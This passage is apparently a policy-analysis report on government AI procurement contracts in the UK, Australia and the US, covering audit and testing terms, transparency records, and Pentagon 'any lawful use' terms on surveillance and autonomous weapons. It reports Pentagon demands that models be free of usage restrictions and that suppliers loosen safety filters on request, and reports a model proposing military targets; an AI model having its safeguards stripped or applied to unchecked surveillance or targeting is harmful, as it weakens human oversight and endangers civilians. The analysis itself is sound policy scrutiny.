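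The schedule for technology services goes further. The version on the Welsh public procurement site, Sell2Wales' *Schedule 28 (ICT Services)* (2025), lets auditors enter the supplier's premises to inspect its technical environment, and review its quality plans and its records of how it designed and tested the system. These rights are close to those in the EU's audit article. An auditor could use them to find out, for example, that the supplier had never tested a speech-recognition tool on Glaswegian accents. The schedule does not expressly entitle the auditor to run that test and, like the EU article, gives no access to a separate developer's premises.

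The most detailed terms cover security. Under GCA's *Call-Off Schedule 9E (Security)*, the buyer or an independent professional assesses the information system that the supplier uses for the contract. The supplier must deal with malicious software, and the schedule provides for an action plan after a breach. The law already requires a supplier acting as a processor of personal data to tell the buyer about a breach of that data without undue delay. Like the incident reports in GSA's drafts, these duties would not normally cover an assistant's wrong answers.

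Ordinary audit terms cover the supplier's books, legal compliance and handling of data, and sometimes its development records. They cover the quality of a model's answers mainly if the buyer has set a measurable standard in the specification, acceptance tests or service levels. The buyer can then treat a bad result as a failure to deliver what it ordered.

The Procurement Act could make such a standard visible to the public. The UK Government's *Mid-Tier Contract* (2026) is guidance on its standard contract for purchases up to about £20 million. According to this guidance, buyers must normally set at least three performance indicators for a contract above £5 million. They must publish the indicators, rate the supplier against them at least once a year and publish the ratings. The Act also provides for notices about breaches. But the buyer chooses the indicators. On a £12 million contract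 for a tax helpline assistant, it could choose uptime, waiting time and cost per call, and the supplier could earn top ratings even if one answer in ten was wrong.

### The contract for large services

The government offers the Cabinet Office's *Model Services Contract* (2023), last revised in September 2025, for complex services above £20 million. Use of the contract is "encouraged" at that value, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Local Government Reorganisation 2026*. The official guidance, the UK Government's *Model Services Contract* (2025), describes it as a starting point for negotiation. The Cabinet Office's *Model Services Contract* (2025) lists the amendments for version 2.2. The headline changes include procurement law, security, staff transfers and data transfers to the United States, and none concerns AI.

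Some of its general terms would nevertheless be useful for AI. In MHCLG's version, the supplier must:

- give three months' notice before it releases new software or an upgrade, except for certain security fixes;
- keep all its software performing to specification in all material respects;
- provide the information the buyer reasonably needs to check compliance;
- make its subcontractors do whatever it has promised to do itself.

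A supplier that breaks either of the first two promises has three working days to fix the breach where practicable, at its own cost, unless the parties agree on a different period. It has 20 working days to fix a failure to provide information.

Three months is much longer than any notice period in the GSA clause, and would be enough time to run thousands of old cases through a new model. Suppliers may not agree to it, since AI developers often release several models a year and withdraw old ones on their own timetable. A supplier that accesses a model over the internet might also argue that the developer's switch to a new version is not a release of "Software" under the contract. A buyer should settle that point in the definitions.

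The strongest warranty, that software will be free from material design and programming errors, covers only software written specially for the buyer. A department that commissions a custom chatbot based on a commercial model would get this warranty for the custom part, but for the model it would have to rely on the specification.

The supplier may not suspend the service because of an unresolved dispute, and it may stop providing it over unpaid bills only if it has the right to terminate the contract for them. As in American federal contracts, the supplier therefore has no right to enforce its usage policy by switching the system off.

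### The transparency standard

The Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is a template for public records about the algorithms that government uses. Government policy has required central departments to use it since February 2024, and the government later extended the requirement to arm's-length bodies that provide public services or deal directly with the public. Both must publish a record for any tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public or interacts with people directly. Exemptions cover matters such as national security. Councils and police forces may publish records but don't have to.

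Each record has a short summary and a longer technical part on the tool's purpose, its data, the human role in decisions, and the risks. If a company supplied the tool, the record also gives the company's name and role, the procurement procedure, and the company's access to government data. The standard makes the public body responsible for providing this information, which it may have to get from the supplier.

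The Model Services Contract probably obliges a supplier to help the buyer publish an algorithmic transparency record. Version 2.2 requires the supplier to help publish "Transparency Information" at no extra cost. It defines that term to include anything the government publishes under its own guidance, which on a natural reading covers such a record. The buyer must still redact what the law exempts, so a supplier that can show its training data are commercially sensitive may keep them out of the record.

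Departments have been slow to publish records. The House of Commons Public Accounts Committee reported in March 2025 that only 33 records existed that January, almost a year after the standard became mandatory. More have appeared since, but it is hard to judge how complete they are without a list of the tools that should have records. If a record is missing, a resident cannot tell whether the department has no such tool, has claimed an exemption or has not yet published the record.

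### Police and defence purchases

PPN 017 is not mandatory for police forces. Some forces use live facial recognition, in which software compares the faces of passers-by with a watchlist. No statute deals specifically with this technology, so forces have relied on their common-law powers and on data protection, equality and human rights law. The College of Policing issued national guidance on its use in 2022, and the Home Office opened a consultation on a dedicated legal framework in December 2025.

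The most important ruling for contracts is the Court of Appeal's 2020 decision in a case brought by Ed Bridges, a Cardiff resident, against South Wales Police. The court held that the force's policies gave officers too much discretion over whom to put on the watchlist and where to use the cameras. It also held that the force had breached its equality duty because it had never satisfied itself that the software was free of unacceptable racial or sex bias. The manufacturer had refused to disclose details of its training data on grounds of commercial confidentiality. The judges found this understandable, but held that the force could not delegate its duty and so could not rely on the company's refusal.

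The ruling binds the police and doesn't change the supplier's contract, but it gives a force a strong reason to insist on test access or independent results before it buys. Testing the product once isn't enough. In December 2025, the National Physical Laboratory published test results for a tool that police use to search a national database with still images. At one setting, the tool wrongly returned a match in 5.5% of searches for Black people and 0.04% for white people. Police can choose the setting, so a contract that binds only the supplier cannot prevent this kind of harm.

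Procurement Pathway's *PPN 017 (PA 2023)* excludes "special regime contracts", which under the Procurement Act include defence and security contracts. The Cabinet Office also warns that its standard contracts need adapting for defence purchases. The Ministry of Defence has its own standard conditions, and the AI purchasing system includes an optional schedule of defence terms.

The ministry's main rule on AI is JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, published in November 2024. A joint service publication, or JSP, directs the armed forces and defence officials. JSP 936 requires project teams to assess ethical risks and manage them from design to disposal, and it makes senior officers in each part of the ministry responsible for compliance. It implements five principles from 2022: human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, the reduction of bias and harm, and reliability.

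Teams need test evidence from a system's maker to show that the system meets these principles, so JSP 936 gives them good reason to demand that evidence in the contract. The supplier's duty to provide it comes from the contract term, and outsiders can seldom see whether a contract includes one. The ministry's 2022 policy opposes weapons that operate without "meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement", but it does not rule out AI in weapons, and it is a commitment about the government's own conduct. A British contract might require a targeting system to have controls for a human operator, but the policy gives the company that built the system no right to object if commanders give the operator two seconds to decide.

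### Memorandums with AI companies

The government has also signed memorandums of understanding with leading AI developers, including Anthropic in February 2025 and OpenAI in July 2025. The memorandums describe shared aims, such as finding uses for the companies' models in public services and working with the government's AI Security Institute. The OpenAI memorandum mentions justice, defence and security, and education as possible areas of use.

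These memorandums are not legally binding and do not commit the government to buy anything. They also leave open who owns the data, who may test a model, and whether a company's usage policy applies to a ministry until the government makes a purchase. In January 2026, Anthropic announced that the government had chosen it to help build an assistant for the GOV.UK website, starting with help for jobseekers. Any enforceable protection for that service has to come from its contract. The memorandums may still matter commercially, because a developer that has spent a year exploring uses with a department will know the department's needs better than a rival does.

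### Would a fixed clause work better?

The usual argument for guidance is that AI purchases differ too much for fixed terms, and that officials can revise guidance faster than they can amend hundreds of signed contracts. Demanding terms can also shut out small companies. A start-up with 15 staff might manage one yearly audit but not a different set of bias tests for every customer. The Model Services Contract guidance similarly warns that unlimited liability can deter bidders and raise prices.

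The last example is also a reason to have a standard clause. Without one, each buyer writes its own requirements, and the start-up must read and price them all. The Cabinet Office defends the Model Services Contract on these grounds, saying it reduces administration, legal costs and negotiation time.

Evidence on practice also supports the critics. The National Audit Office, Parliament's spending watchdog, surveyed 87 government bodies in late 2023 and found that 32 had already deployed AI, so many buyers were learning as they bought. Its January 2025 report on technology suppliers found that central procurement guidance did not deal with all the complexities of digital contracts. The Public Accounts Committee has called for stronger digital procurement so that more AI suppliers can compete. *Spending wisely* (2024), a study of local government purchasing by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a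 research body, found the guidance scattered and hard to apply, with no clear account of what terms such as fairness require. Councils can use the national standard contracts, but these don't set out how to test a tool for fairness either.

Buyers who know what terms they want may still have trouble adding them. Crown Commercial Service reminds officials that both the framework and procurement law must permit any amendment to a framework's terms, and the Mid-Tier guidance advises against using a framework contract that needs substantial changes. A modest testing schedule would probably be allowed, but a cautious official without a lawyer might leave it out.

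The need for flexibility is a good reason not to impose one mandatory AI clause on every purchase, but it doesn't justify having no optional clause. The government's policy note on carbon emissions came with a contract schedule that buyers of mid-sized contracts can include or delete. Its standard contracts include clauses that support its policy on payments to subcontractors. PPN 017, its note on AI, came with three sample questions but no contract clause. An optional AI schedule could offer light terms for meeting software and strict terms for systems that help decide people's benefits.

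## Ready-made AI clauses in Australia and in American cities

Australia's federal government, unlike the United Kingdom's, publishes optional AI clauses that officials can copy into a contract and fill in. In the United States, a coalition of local governments that began in San José, California, publishes a disclosure form for AI suppliers and a model agreement to go with it.

### The Australian clauses

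Australia's Digital Transformation Agency (DTA), which helps federal departments buy technology, issued version 2.0 of its AI model clauses on 17 March 2025, according to Hogan Lovells' *Australia's Model Clauses provide framework for AI procurement*. The clauses supplement a contract. Pollock (2025) reported in *DTA exploring AI use in tender evaluations* that the agency added a complete contract template in October 2025 for AI that suppliers deliver as a cloud service.

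One set of clauses covers services, where the supplier uses AI in its own work, and another covers systems, where the supplier provides the AI. AGS's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) model clauses* (2025), a summary by the government lawyers who helped to write the clauses, gives the examples of a consultant who prepares reports with AI and a company that builds a chatbot for a government website. A town council would need the terms for services if it hired a firm that used AI to write up recordings of its meetings, and the terms for systems if it subscribed to the transcription tool itself.

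No federal rule requires agencies to adopt the full set of clauses, and the DTA offers the contract template "as guidance only". Dawson, Clarke and colleagues (2025), in *New model clauses for AI and what they mean for procurement*, call the clauses "quite buyer friendly" and expect suppliers to ask for changes, especially where the buyer controls the system's input data.

### Suppliers that use AI in their work

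Under the terms for services, a supplier needs written approval before it uses AI. It must check the output, record which systems it used and what data they processed, and keep banned systems out of its work and its supply chain. The usual example of a banned system is one made by DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose products federal agencies must remove from their computers.

*The DTA's Model AI Clauses*, by the Australian law firm Mallesons, advises agencies not to copy these terms uncritically. A consultant would need approval to use AI even for background research, and a software company would need it for help with coding. On a large project, separate approvals for each use could delay the work. The supplier must hand over records only while it is using AI on the contract, so a buyer that finds an error a year later may not get them. Mallesons also doubts that quality checks can make an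 AI system reliable. A supplier can more realistically promise that a person will check the finished report.

Australia's Department of Finance has put AI terms into the standard work orders for two panels, or lists of pre-approved suppliers, that cover consultants and contract staff. An agency either consents to the supplier's use of AI or refuses it. If it consents, the supplier may use only the systems the agency approves, and must check the output and keep detailed records.

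Oberon Review's *New AI plan for the APS sets out expectations for contractors* reports that the government's AI plan of November 2025 also requires suppliers on these panels to disclose any planned use of AI when they quote for work. Deloitte had recently refunded part of its fee for a government report that contained AI-generated errors. Norton Rose Fulbright's *The Australian Public Service AI Plan 2025* lists another promised clause, confirming that contractors remain responsible for their work whether or not they used generative AI. Contractors would normally be responsible without the clause, but it makes it harder for them to use AI as an excuse.

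### Suppliers that sell an AI system

The Digital Transformation Agency's *AI Contract Template (Cloud version)* has one set of AI terms for off-the-shelf systems and another for systems that the supplier builds or adapts. These are the main terms for off-the-shelf systems:

| Subject | Standard wording | Optional additions |
|---|---|---|
| Underlying model | The supplier may use only a model that the buyer has named or approved | None |
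| Human oversight | People must be able to monitor the system, and the supplier's staff must understand its limits | Guidance for the buyer's staff on when to disregard the output |
| Testing | The buyer may test; the supplier must test for bias and harm | A trial, after which the buyer may walk away |
| Records | The system keeps automatic logs, and the buyer can see them throughout the contract | Any other records the buyer lists |
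| Incident notice | The supplier must immediately report known or suspected incidents and hazards | Notice of incorrect output, unexpected behaviour or unlawful operation |
| Right to stop | The buyer gets a "circuit breaker" that halts the system at once | None |
| Audit | The buyer may enter premises and copy records after reasonable notice | Risk assessments, training data records and bias assessments on request |

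The incident-reporting term covers more than the GSA clause. Incidents include discrimination, breaches of law, infringements of rights and disruption to a government service, so a chatbot misinforming pensioners would probably count. A hazard is anything that "could plausibly lead" to an incident. The supplier must also stop the system as soon as it learns of either.

Taken literally, that would make many AI products unusable. A transcription tool that sometimes drops the word "not" would be a hazard from its first day, because the error could plausibly cause an official to act on the wrong decision. In practice the supplier will decide which hazards are serious, unless the buyer gives examples in its specification. The more careful terms for custom-built systems make the automatic stop optional and require the supplier to call the buyer first if stopping would cause worse and irreversible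 harm.

The audit right is more generous than the one in the EU's high-risk clauses. It has no annual limit, each side pays its own costs, and the supplier must promptly fix any failure to comply that the audit finds.

The template also protects the buyer from the supplier's own terms. A licence that an employee accepts by clicking "I agree" has no effect. As in the British order for medical AI, a usage policy restricts the government only if the parties write it into the contract.

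A supplier's liability is limited to three times the contract price unless the parties choose another figure. The limit does not apply to personal injury or to breaches of privacy or statute, the last of which would include unlawful discrimination. The supplier must also ensure that the system "does not cause harm to any person", which few companies could safely promise about a language model.

Buyers should check the template's details before using it. In the off-the-shelf set, the clause that lets the buyer refuse a new model refers to requests under clause 44, which is in the custom-built set that the buyer is instructed to delete. A drafting note also suggests entering a liability limit of $0 "so that no limitation will apply", but the clause itself limits liability to whatever amount the parties enter. A buyer that followed the note and then deleted it, as instructed, might sign a contract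 under which the supplier owes nothing for most breaches.

People affected by a system get little from the off-the-shelf terms beyond the duties on fairness and harm. The custom-built set includes an optional requirement that the system be transparent enough for these people to understand how it reached a decision.

### The GovAI Coalition

San José's digital privacy staff had trouble getting AI companies to explain how their products handled data. According to the City of San José's *Government AI Coalition*, colleagues in other governments had the same problem, and about 50 agencies joined the coalition's first meeting in November 2023. The coalition had more than 150 members when it released its templates in March 2024 (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). It has since grown to more than 600 public bodies, according to *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026), a study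 of how suppliers and agencies use the coalition's disclosure form.

Suppliers answer 23 open questions on the GovAI Coalition's *FactSheet for AI Systems*. The questions cover what the system does, where buyers should use it, what data it was trained on, how well it performs and whether anyone independent has evaluated it. The coalition publishes completed sheets in a searchable registry. A supplier must submit one to join the coalition and, in practice, to sell to its members.

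A FactSheet is a description and does not by itself bind the supplier. The coalition's vendor agreement, which Carnegie describes as standard contractual clauses for AI, is meant to provide the binding terms. The GovAI Coalition tells agencies to give both documents to their purchasing teams. For the answers on the sheet to become enforceable, the signed agreement has to settle four things:

- Performance: which of the supplier's figures it must keep meeting, and on what data.
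- Monitoring: who measures the results, how often, and whether a new version requires a new test.
- Incidents: which failures the supplier must report, and how quickly. The coalition's separate incident response plan does not settle this, because it is for the agency's own staff.
- Audit: whether the agency can see the tests behind the supplier's figures or run its own.

The second and fourth points matter because the sheets contain so little evidence. Kuehnert and colleagues scored all 39 sheets that suppliers had submitted to the coalition by October 2025. Suppliers explained the intended use fairly well, and 16 sheets got the top score for it. But 22 sheets got the lowest score on training data, with answers such as "tens of thousands of images". On performance, 21 sheets contained no results, though most of those mentioned a measure without giving a number. Where suppliers did report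 accuracy, they had usually tested it on their own private data. One supplier claimed "90% response accuracy based on internal testing", which a buyer cannot check or compare with a rival's figure.

The coalition's reviewers mainly check that a sheet is complete, so a vague answer can pass. Interviews with nine suppliers and ten public officials help explain why answers are vague. Suppliers worried about lawsuits and competitors. Several suppliers and some officials saw the public registry as a place to advertise. One official said they did not care how the AI worked, only how it solved the problem.

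### A transcription tool for a small council

Suppose a council with no technical staff wants to pay $12,000 for a year's use of an AI tool that transcribes its public meetings. The two templates leave different blanks:

| Point | GovAI FactSheet | Australian template | What the council clerk can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The supplier chooses a measure and gives a result | The buyer writes a standard into the specification | Errors in transcripts of old meetings |
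| Training data | The supplier describes it | The supplier must reduce bias, but no figure applies | Whether some speakers get worse transcripts |
| Trial | None; the contract must provide it | The buyer sets the length and end date | Whether the tool works on the council's own recordings |
| Liability | None; the contract must provide it | The buyer enters an amount, or the limit is three times the price | The figure: $36,000 if left blank |

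The clerk can test accuracy without understanding the software. The usual measure is the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken. The clerk types out 1,000 words from an old recording and compares them with the tool's version. If the tool got 30 words wrong, left out 15 and added 5, its error rate is 5%.

The same test can show whose speech is transcribed least accurately. If speakers with strong accents said 200 of those words and account for 24 of the 50 errors, their error rate is 12%, against about 3% for everyone else. The council could then write two error limits into the contract, one for all speakers combined and one for any single group. It should still have someone check every motion and vote, because changing "not carried" to "carried" reverses the result but counts as only one error.

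The clerk can't verify some other points, such as which model the tool uses and where the recordings go. She could ask the supplier and make its written replies part of the contract, so that a false answer is at least a breach.

The Australian template runs to more than 170 pages, which is far too long for this purchase. The AI terms for off-the-shelf systems take up about ten pages, but they rely on definitions and on audit and liability terms elsewhere in the document, so the council could not use them on their own. According to AGS, the March clauses forbid the supplier to put the buyer's data into an AI system unless the contract allows it. A clerk who copied that term without adding an exception would prohibit the transcription the council was paying for.

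### Do small buyers gain bargaining power?

A shared text saves suppliers work, and if many customers expect the same form, a supplier that refuses it could lose more business. San José's experience partly supports this, since companies that hesitated to answer one city now submit sheets to a public registry. One supplier told Kuehnert and colleagues that sharing more information brought better opportunities with state and local governments.

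But each council in the coalition negotiates and signs its own contract, so a supplier that rejects one council's terms can still sell to the next. Kuehnert and colleagues report that hundreds of suppliers have used the FactSheet, yet only 39 had submitted a completed sheet to the coalition after a year and a half. The suppliers they interviewed were small, with at most 200 staff, and one valued "any exposure, especially for small companies". The largest AI developers need a council's attention much less, and the interviews do not show how they respond.

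Evidence about the contract terms is weaker still. There seems to be no public count of suppliers that have signed or refused the coalition's vendor agreement, or of Australian contracts that contain the model clauses. Even with a shared text, the clerk has to choose the numbers herself, which is the problem Sanchez-Graells found in the EU clauses. She must then persuade the supplier to accept them.

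The Federation of American Scientists wants states to require a fact sheet before they award or renew any AI contract. That would produce more fact sheets, but suppliers already fill them in without giving useful results. A stricter rule would reject any sheet without a performance figure and the data behind it. A state could insist on this more safely than a council acting alone, which might lose its only bidder.

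Joint purchasing would probably help small buyers more than a joint template would. The master agreement that Wisconsin used to buy Google's services pooled the demand of many states, but it predates these AI clauses. If the states put the coalition's terms into the next such agreement, a supplier that refused them would lose access to every government buying through it. The states would first have to agree on one text, and large suppliers would bargain hard over it, but a small council could then order on those terms without negotiating.

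## The Pentagon's "any lawful use" term, surveillance and lethal force

The EU and Australian clauses put most of their duties on the supplier, while the Pentagon's best-known AI term removes limits on the buyer. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use", even if the supplier's usage policy forbids it. What the term permits therefore depends on the laws and policies that govern surveillance and weapons, which leave wide gaps.

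### The prototype agreements of July 2025

In July 2025 the Pentagon signed prototype agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. Albon (2025), in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*, reported that the companies would help the Pentagon develop AI workflows for national security missions. Anthropic's was a two-year "other transaction" agreement, according to Tillipman, so the two sides had to negotiate their own rules on disputes and termination.

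Little was known about the contents until The Intercept, a news site, sued under the Freedom of Information Act and obtained more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted. According to its article *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, the companies agreed to build tools to "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". The planned uses ranged from logistics and intelligence analysis to "warfighting".

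Much of the text covers information that the Pentagon and the companies would share with each other. The Pentagon could brief the companies on missions, threats and its plans for AI, and give them data for testing models on military tasks. In return, the companies would brief officials on their models' performance and take part in simulated crises. They would also forecast the risks of their own future products, which Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, considers a conflict of interest. She would prefer independent assessments.

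All four agreements also mention refining models for "autonomous systems". Sophia Goodfriend, a researcher at Cambridge, thinks this casts doubt on the limits that some of the companies later announced. The wording is a reason for suspicion but doesn't prove that the agreements contradict those limits, because an autonomous system can be a supply truck as well as a weapon.

In early 2026 the Pentagon sought amendments that would put the tools on its classified networks. Three companies signed, but the fourth, Anthropic, refused to sign without explicit bans on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon responded by excluding Anthropic as a supply-chain risk.

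### Hegseth's order for standard wording

Hegseth's AI strategy for the Department of War, dated 9 January 2026, gave the department's head of acquisition 180 days, until 8 July, to put standard "any lawful use" language into any contract for AI services. Hegseth also wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". This second instruction may reach beyond contract terms, because a refusal built into the model limits its use as effectively as a written policy. Tillipman reads it as covering technical safeguards too.

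The strategy puts speed first. Hegseth told the department to treat moving too slowly as a bigger danger than "imperfect alignment". He wanted new models in use within 30 days of their public release. He also set up a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive requirements not set by statute. He listed testing and certification among the areas where the department had to remove "blockers".

Hegseth did not supply the clause, define "lawful" or explain how to settle a disagreement about it. LexBlog, a network of legal blogs, noted after his speech on the strategy that the contract language was not yet public. The department still does not appear to have published a standard text, though one may exist in unreleased contracts.

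Like the GSA clause, the order's term binds a developer only if the developer has agreed to it. This also leaves a gap when a model reaches the government through another company's product, as Anthropic's Claude reached classified networks through Palantir's platform.

### "All lawful purposes"

OpenAI signed its amendment for classified networks on 27 February 2026 and published extracts the next day. After protests from users and AI company staff, it announced further wording on surveillance on 2 March. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) contains both sets of terms. They are the most detailed Pentagon terms any of these suppliers has published, but unpublished parts of the contract could change their meaning.

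The first sentence of the extract lets the department use the system for "all lawful purposes", "consistent with applicable law, operational requirements, and well-established ...". The requirement to follow applicable law forbids only uses that are already illegal. The department sets its own operational requirements, and the extract does not identify the protocols.

The department's lawyers first decide whether a use is lawful. A court could overrule them, but only if someone with a right to sue brings a case, and people under secret surveillance rarely know they are being watched. Congress can change what is lawful by passing a statute. The president can revise an executive order, and the department can rewrite its own policies.

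OpenAI says that later changes to the surveillance and weapons rules won't loosen the contract, because the contract refers to those rules "as they exist today". The published wording only partly supports this. One sentence cites a Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons by its date, 25 January 2023, but the others refer to "applicable law" or "Department policy" with no date.

In *All Lawful Use*, a guest post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, anonymous readers who consulted an expert in national security law call OpenAI's interpretation highly non-standard and doubt that it would hold if the law changed. Judging by the published text, they are probably right, although a definition elsewhere in the contract could support OpenAI.

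### Lethal force and Directive 3000.09

In the next sentence, the parties agree that the system will not "independently direct" an autonomous weapon "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The ban applies only where another rule already requires human control. General law on the use of force still applies, including the rule against attacking civilians. But the guest authors know of no statute specifically on autonomous weapons, which leaves department policy as the source of any requirement for human control.

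The policy is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon, such as a homing missile that locks on after launch (DefenseScoop, 2023), engages only targets that an operator has selected.

Under the directive, both kinds must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Both must pass rigorous hardware and software checks and realistic operational tests. Senior officials must also approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. The deputy secretary can waive this review, except for the legal part, when the military need is urgent.

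The directive doesn't ban autonomous weapons. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who presented the 2023 revision, said it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023). The US government calls "appropriate" a flexible term whose meaning can differ between weapons, types of warfare and even functions of the same weapon.

This flexibility weakens OpenAI's clause. A commander might choose the area, the time and the type of target, then release a swarm of drones that picks the individual targets. If the department considers that an appropriate use of human judgement, its policy does not require human control over each strike, and the clause would not stop a model from directing the swarm. The clause would apply if officials skipped a human approval that their own rules required. OpenAI's promise on "other high-stakes decisions" likewise covers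 only decisions that already need a person's approval.

The sentence on testing is firmer, because it requires rigorous testing before any use of AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems and cites the 2023 directive by date. OpenAI can reasonably argue that this duty would still apply if the directive were weakened or Hegseth's new board granted a waiver.

On 5 June 2026, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered an update to the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year. A new version may already exist, but none appears to be public, so it is unclear which text the department now follows. The memorandum also provides for a classified annex.

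A week after the order, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Hegseth with concerns that a rapid update could shorten testing or reduce commanders' ability to exercise judgement. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, asks for a wider definition of an autonomous weapon. It says that officials still picture a drone or a missile, although the software that assigns targets to hundreds of drones can also "select and engage". This matters for OpenAI's terms because a large language model is more likely to be used in that software than inside a missile.

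Much of the military's lethal use of AI falls outside these rules. In 2026 American forces used Claude in the war with Iran, where it reportedly generated proposed targets. A model that proposes a target for an officer to approve does not "independently direct" a weapon, even if the officer spends very little time on the decision. *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense* (Laperruque, 2026) describes an Israeli targeting system, Lavender, whose operators spent less than a minute on each target and regarded themselves as a "stamp of approval".

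The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to adopt a "five-second rule" to keep human control meaningful, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). The rule would prevent reflexive approvals, but Lavender's operators might well have complied with it.

A statute would make OpenAI's condition more specific. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a defence bill that a Senate committee approved in June 2026. The bill would write the directive's review process into law and require weapons to have human supervision, a way to intervene or stop them, and records of how they selected targets. It would also bar AI from any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. The House version defers more to the Pentagon, and Liang thought it uncertain whether the Senate text would pass.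 If it did, a contract tied to the law would take on these requirements, but OpenAI would lose that advantage if its contract freezes the rules of early 2026.

### Surveillance and bought location data

OpenAI's original terms on surveillance list several sources of law:

- The Fourth Amendment prohibits unreasonable searches.
- The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) generally requires an order from a special court before agencies wiretap people in the United States for foreign intelligence.
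- Executive Order 12333 sets rules for intelligence work, including much that FISA does not cover.
- The National Security Act of 1947 mainly organises the intelligence agencies and requires them to inform Congress.

None of these clearly prohibits the government from buying data about Americans. Laperruque, a surveillance specialist at the Center for Democracy & Technology writing in a personal capacity, notes that US Special Operations Command bought bulk location data from a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users. If 1% of those users were American, the military bought location data on 980,000 Americans.

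In 2018 the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to get location records from a phone company. A guest post on Astral Codex Ten treats some phone location data as protected for that reason, but the ruling concerned records that the government had demanded. The Defense Intelligence Agency told a senator in 2021 that it did not think the ruling required a warrant for data it bought. According to Laperruque, no independent court has ruled on these purchases, and the executive branch has never published its full legal reasoning.

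Until recently, the main obstacle to using such data was labour. A few analysts could not study the movements of a million people or read a month of everyone's messages. The guest authors point out that an AI model could do both and give each citizen a "presumed loyalty" score.

The February wording gave little protection. It banned "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information", so a programme with any constraint might be allowed. The department could also argue that data on sale is not private, since its intelligence manual classifies information the public can buy as publicly available.

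The March wording is better. It says the military may not "intentionally" use the system for domestic surveillance of "U.S. persons and nationals". The department understands this to prohibit "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of them, including through the purchase or use of commercially acquired personal data. The following table applies this wording to a military command that holds the prayer app's data and wants a model to analyse it.

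| Task for the model | Existing law | March wording |
|---|---|---|
| Find phones that visited a militant camp in Syria, knowing that some owners are American | No clear ban | Probably allowed, because any tracking of Americans is incidental |
| Trace one named American for a month | Disputed, since no court has ruled on bought data | Forbidden on an ordinary reading |
| Score every American in the data as a possible threat | Few specific limits, though singling people out by religion may be unconstitutional | Probably forbidden as deliberate monitoring, but the department might call it analysis |
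| Trace a foreign student in Ohio | The same dispute over bought data | Not covered, because a student on a visa is not a "U.S. person" |

The first task, domestic surveillance, is prohibited only when done "intentionally". Intelligence agencies have long collected Americans' data while targeting foreigners, and they call this collection incidental. Tillipman warns that without a definition of domestic surveillance, or controls on incidental results, the qualifier "may swallow the prohibition". Officials could describe almost any large search as a search for foreigners.

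The third depends on what counts as surveillance. The government has argued for years that only the original collection of data counts, not later searches of its own databases. The March wording partly addresses this by adding "tracking" and "monitoring" and by mentioning the use of data as well as its purchase. But the published terms don't define those words, and the laws cited in the contract generally don't either.

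A third difficulty is the opening phrase, "Consistent with applicable laws". It could explain why the parties agreed to the ban or limit the ban to surveillance that is already illegal. Tillipman thinks the structure of the terms favours the second reading. The sentence about bought data would then add little, since the department considers such purchases legal. An ordinary reader would expect that sentence to add more, because it begins "For the avoidance of doubt". The department would still be the first to interpret the term, and the two parties can agree to rewrite it at any time.

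OpenAI also says the department affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, will not use the service without a new agreement. Laperruque calls this restriction meaningful but asks how it would apply in a joint task force, or if an intelligence agency asked another military office to run a search on its behalf.

### Google's terms and the limits Anthropic sought

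Google amended its own agreement on 27 April 2026, and The Information revealed the terms. eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* quotes the main passage, in which the parties agree that the system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control", and that these are not its intended uses. Google gets no right to "control or veto lawful government operational decision-making", and must help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks.

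"Should not" is weaker than "shall not", which lawyers normally use for a duty. The phrase about oversight may also apply to both halves of the sentence, which would make mass surveillance acceptable with enough oversight. But the passage expressly covers the selection of targets, which OpenAI's published terms don't mention. Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, criticised his employer's deal as "aspirational language with no legal restrictions".

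| Question | Limits Anthropic sought | OpenAI's published terms | Google's reported terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic surveillance | No mass surveillance, even where it is lawful | No intentional surveillance of U.S. persons, "consistent with applicable laws" | Not intended without appropriate oversight |
| Autonomous weapons | No fully autonomous weapons | No independent direction where existing rules require human control | Not intended without appropriate oversight |
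| Who interprets the limit first | The supplier, which would keep the power to enforce it | The department | The department |
| Effect of a looser law | None | None according to OpenAI, but the wording is unclear | Unclear |

An explicit ban like the ones Anthropic wanted does not depend on the law, so a new directive or a secret legal opinion could not remove it. It would still need interpretation. "Mass" surveillance could mean surveillance of a thousand people or a million, and an engineer might consider a weapon fully autonomous when the officer who launched it does not. The main difference between such a ban and the "any lawful use" term is who answers these questions during an operation.

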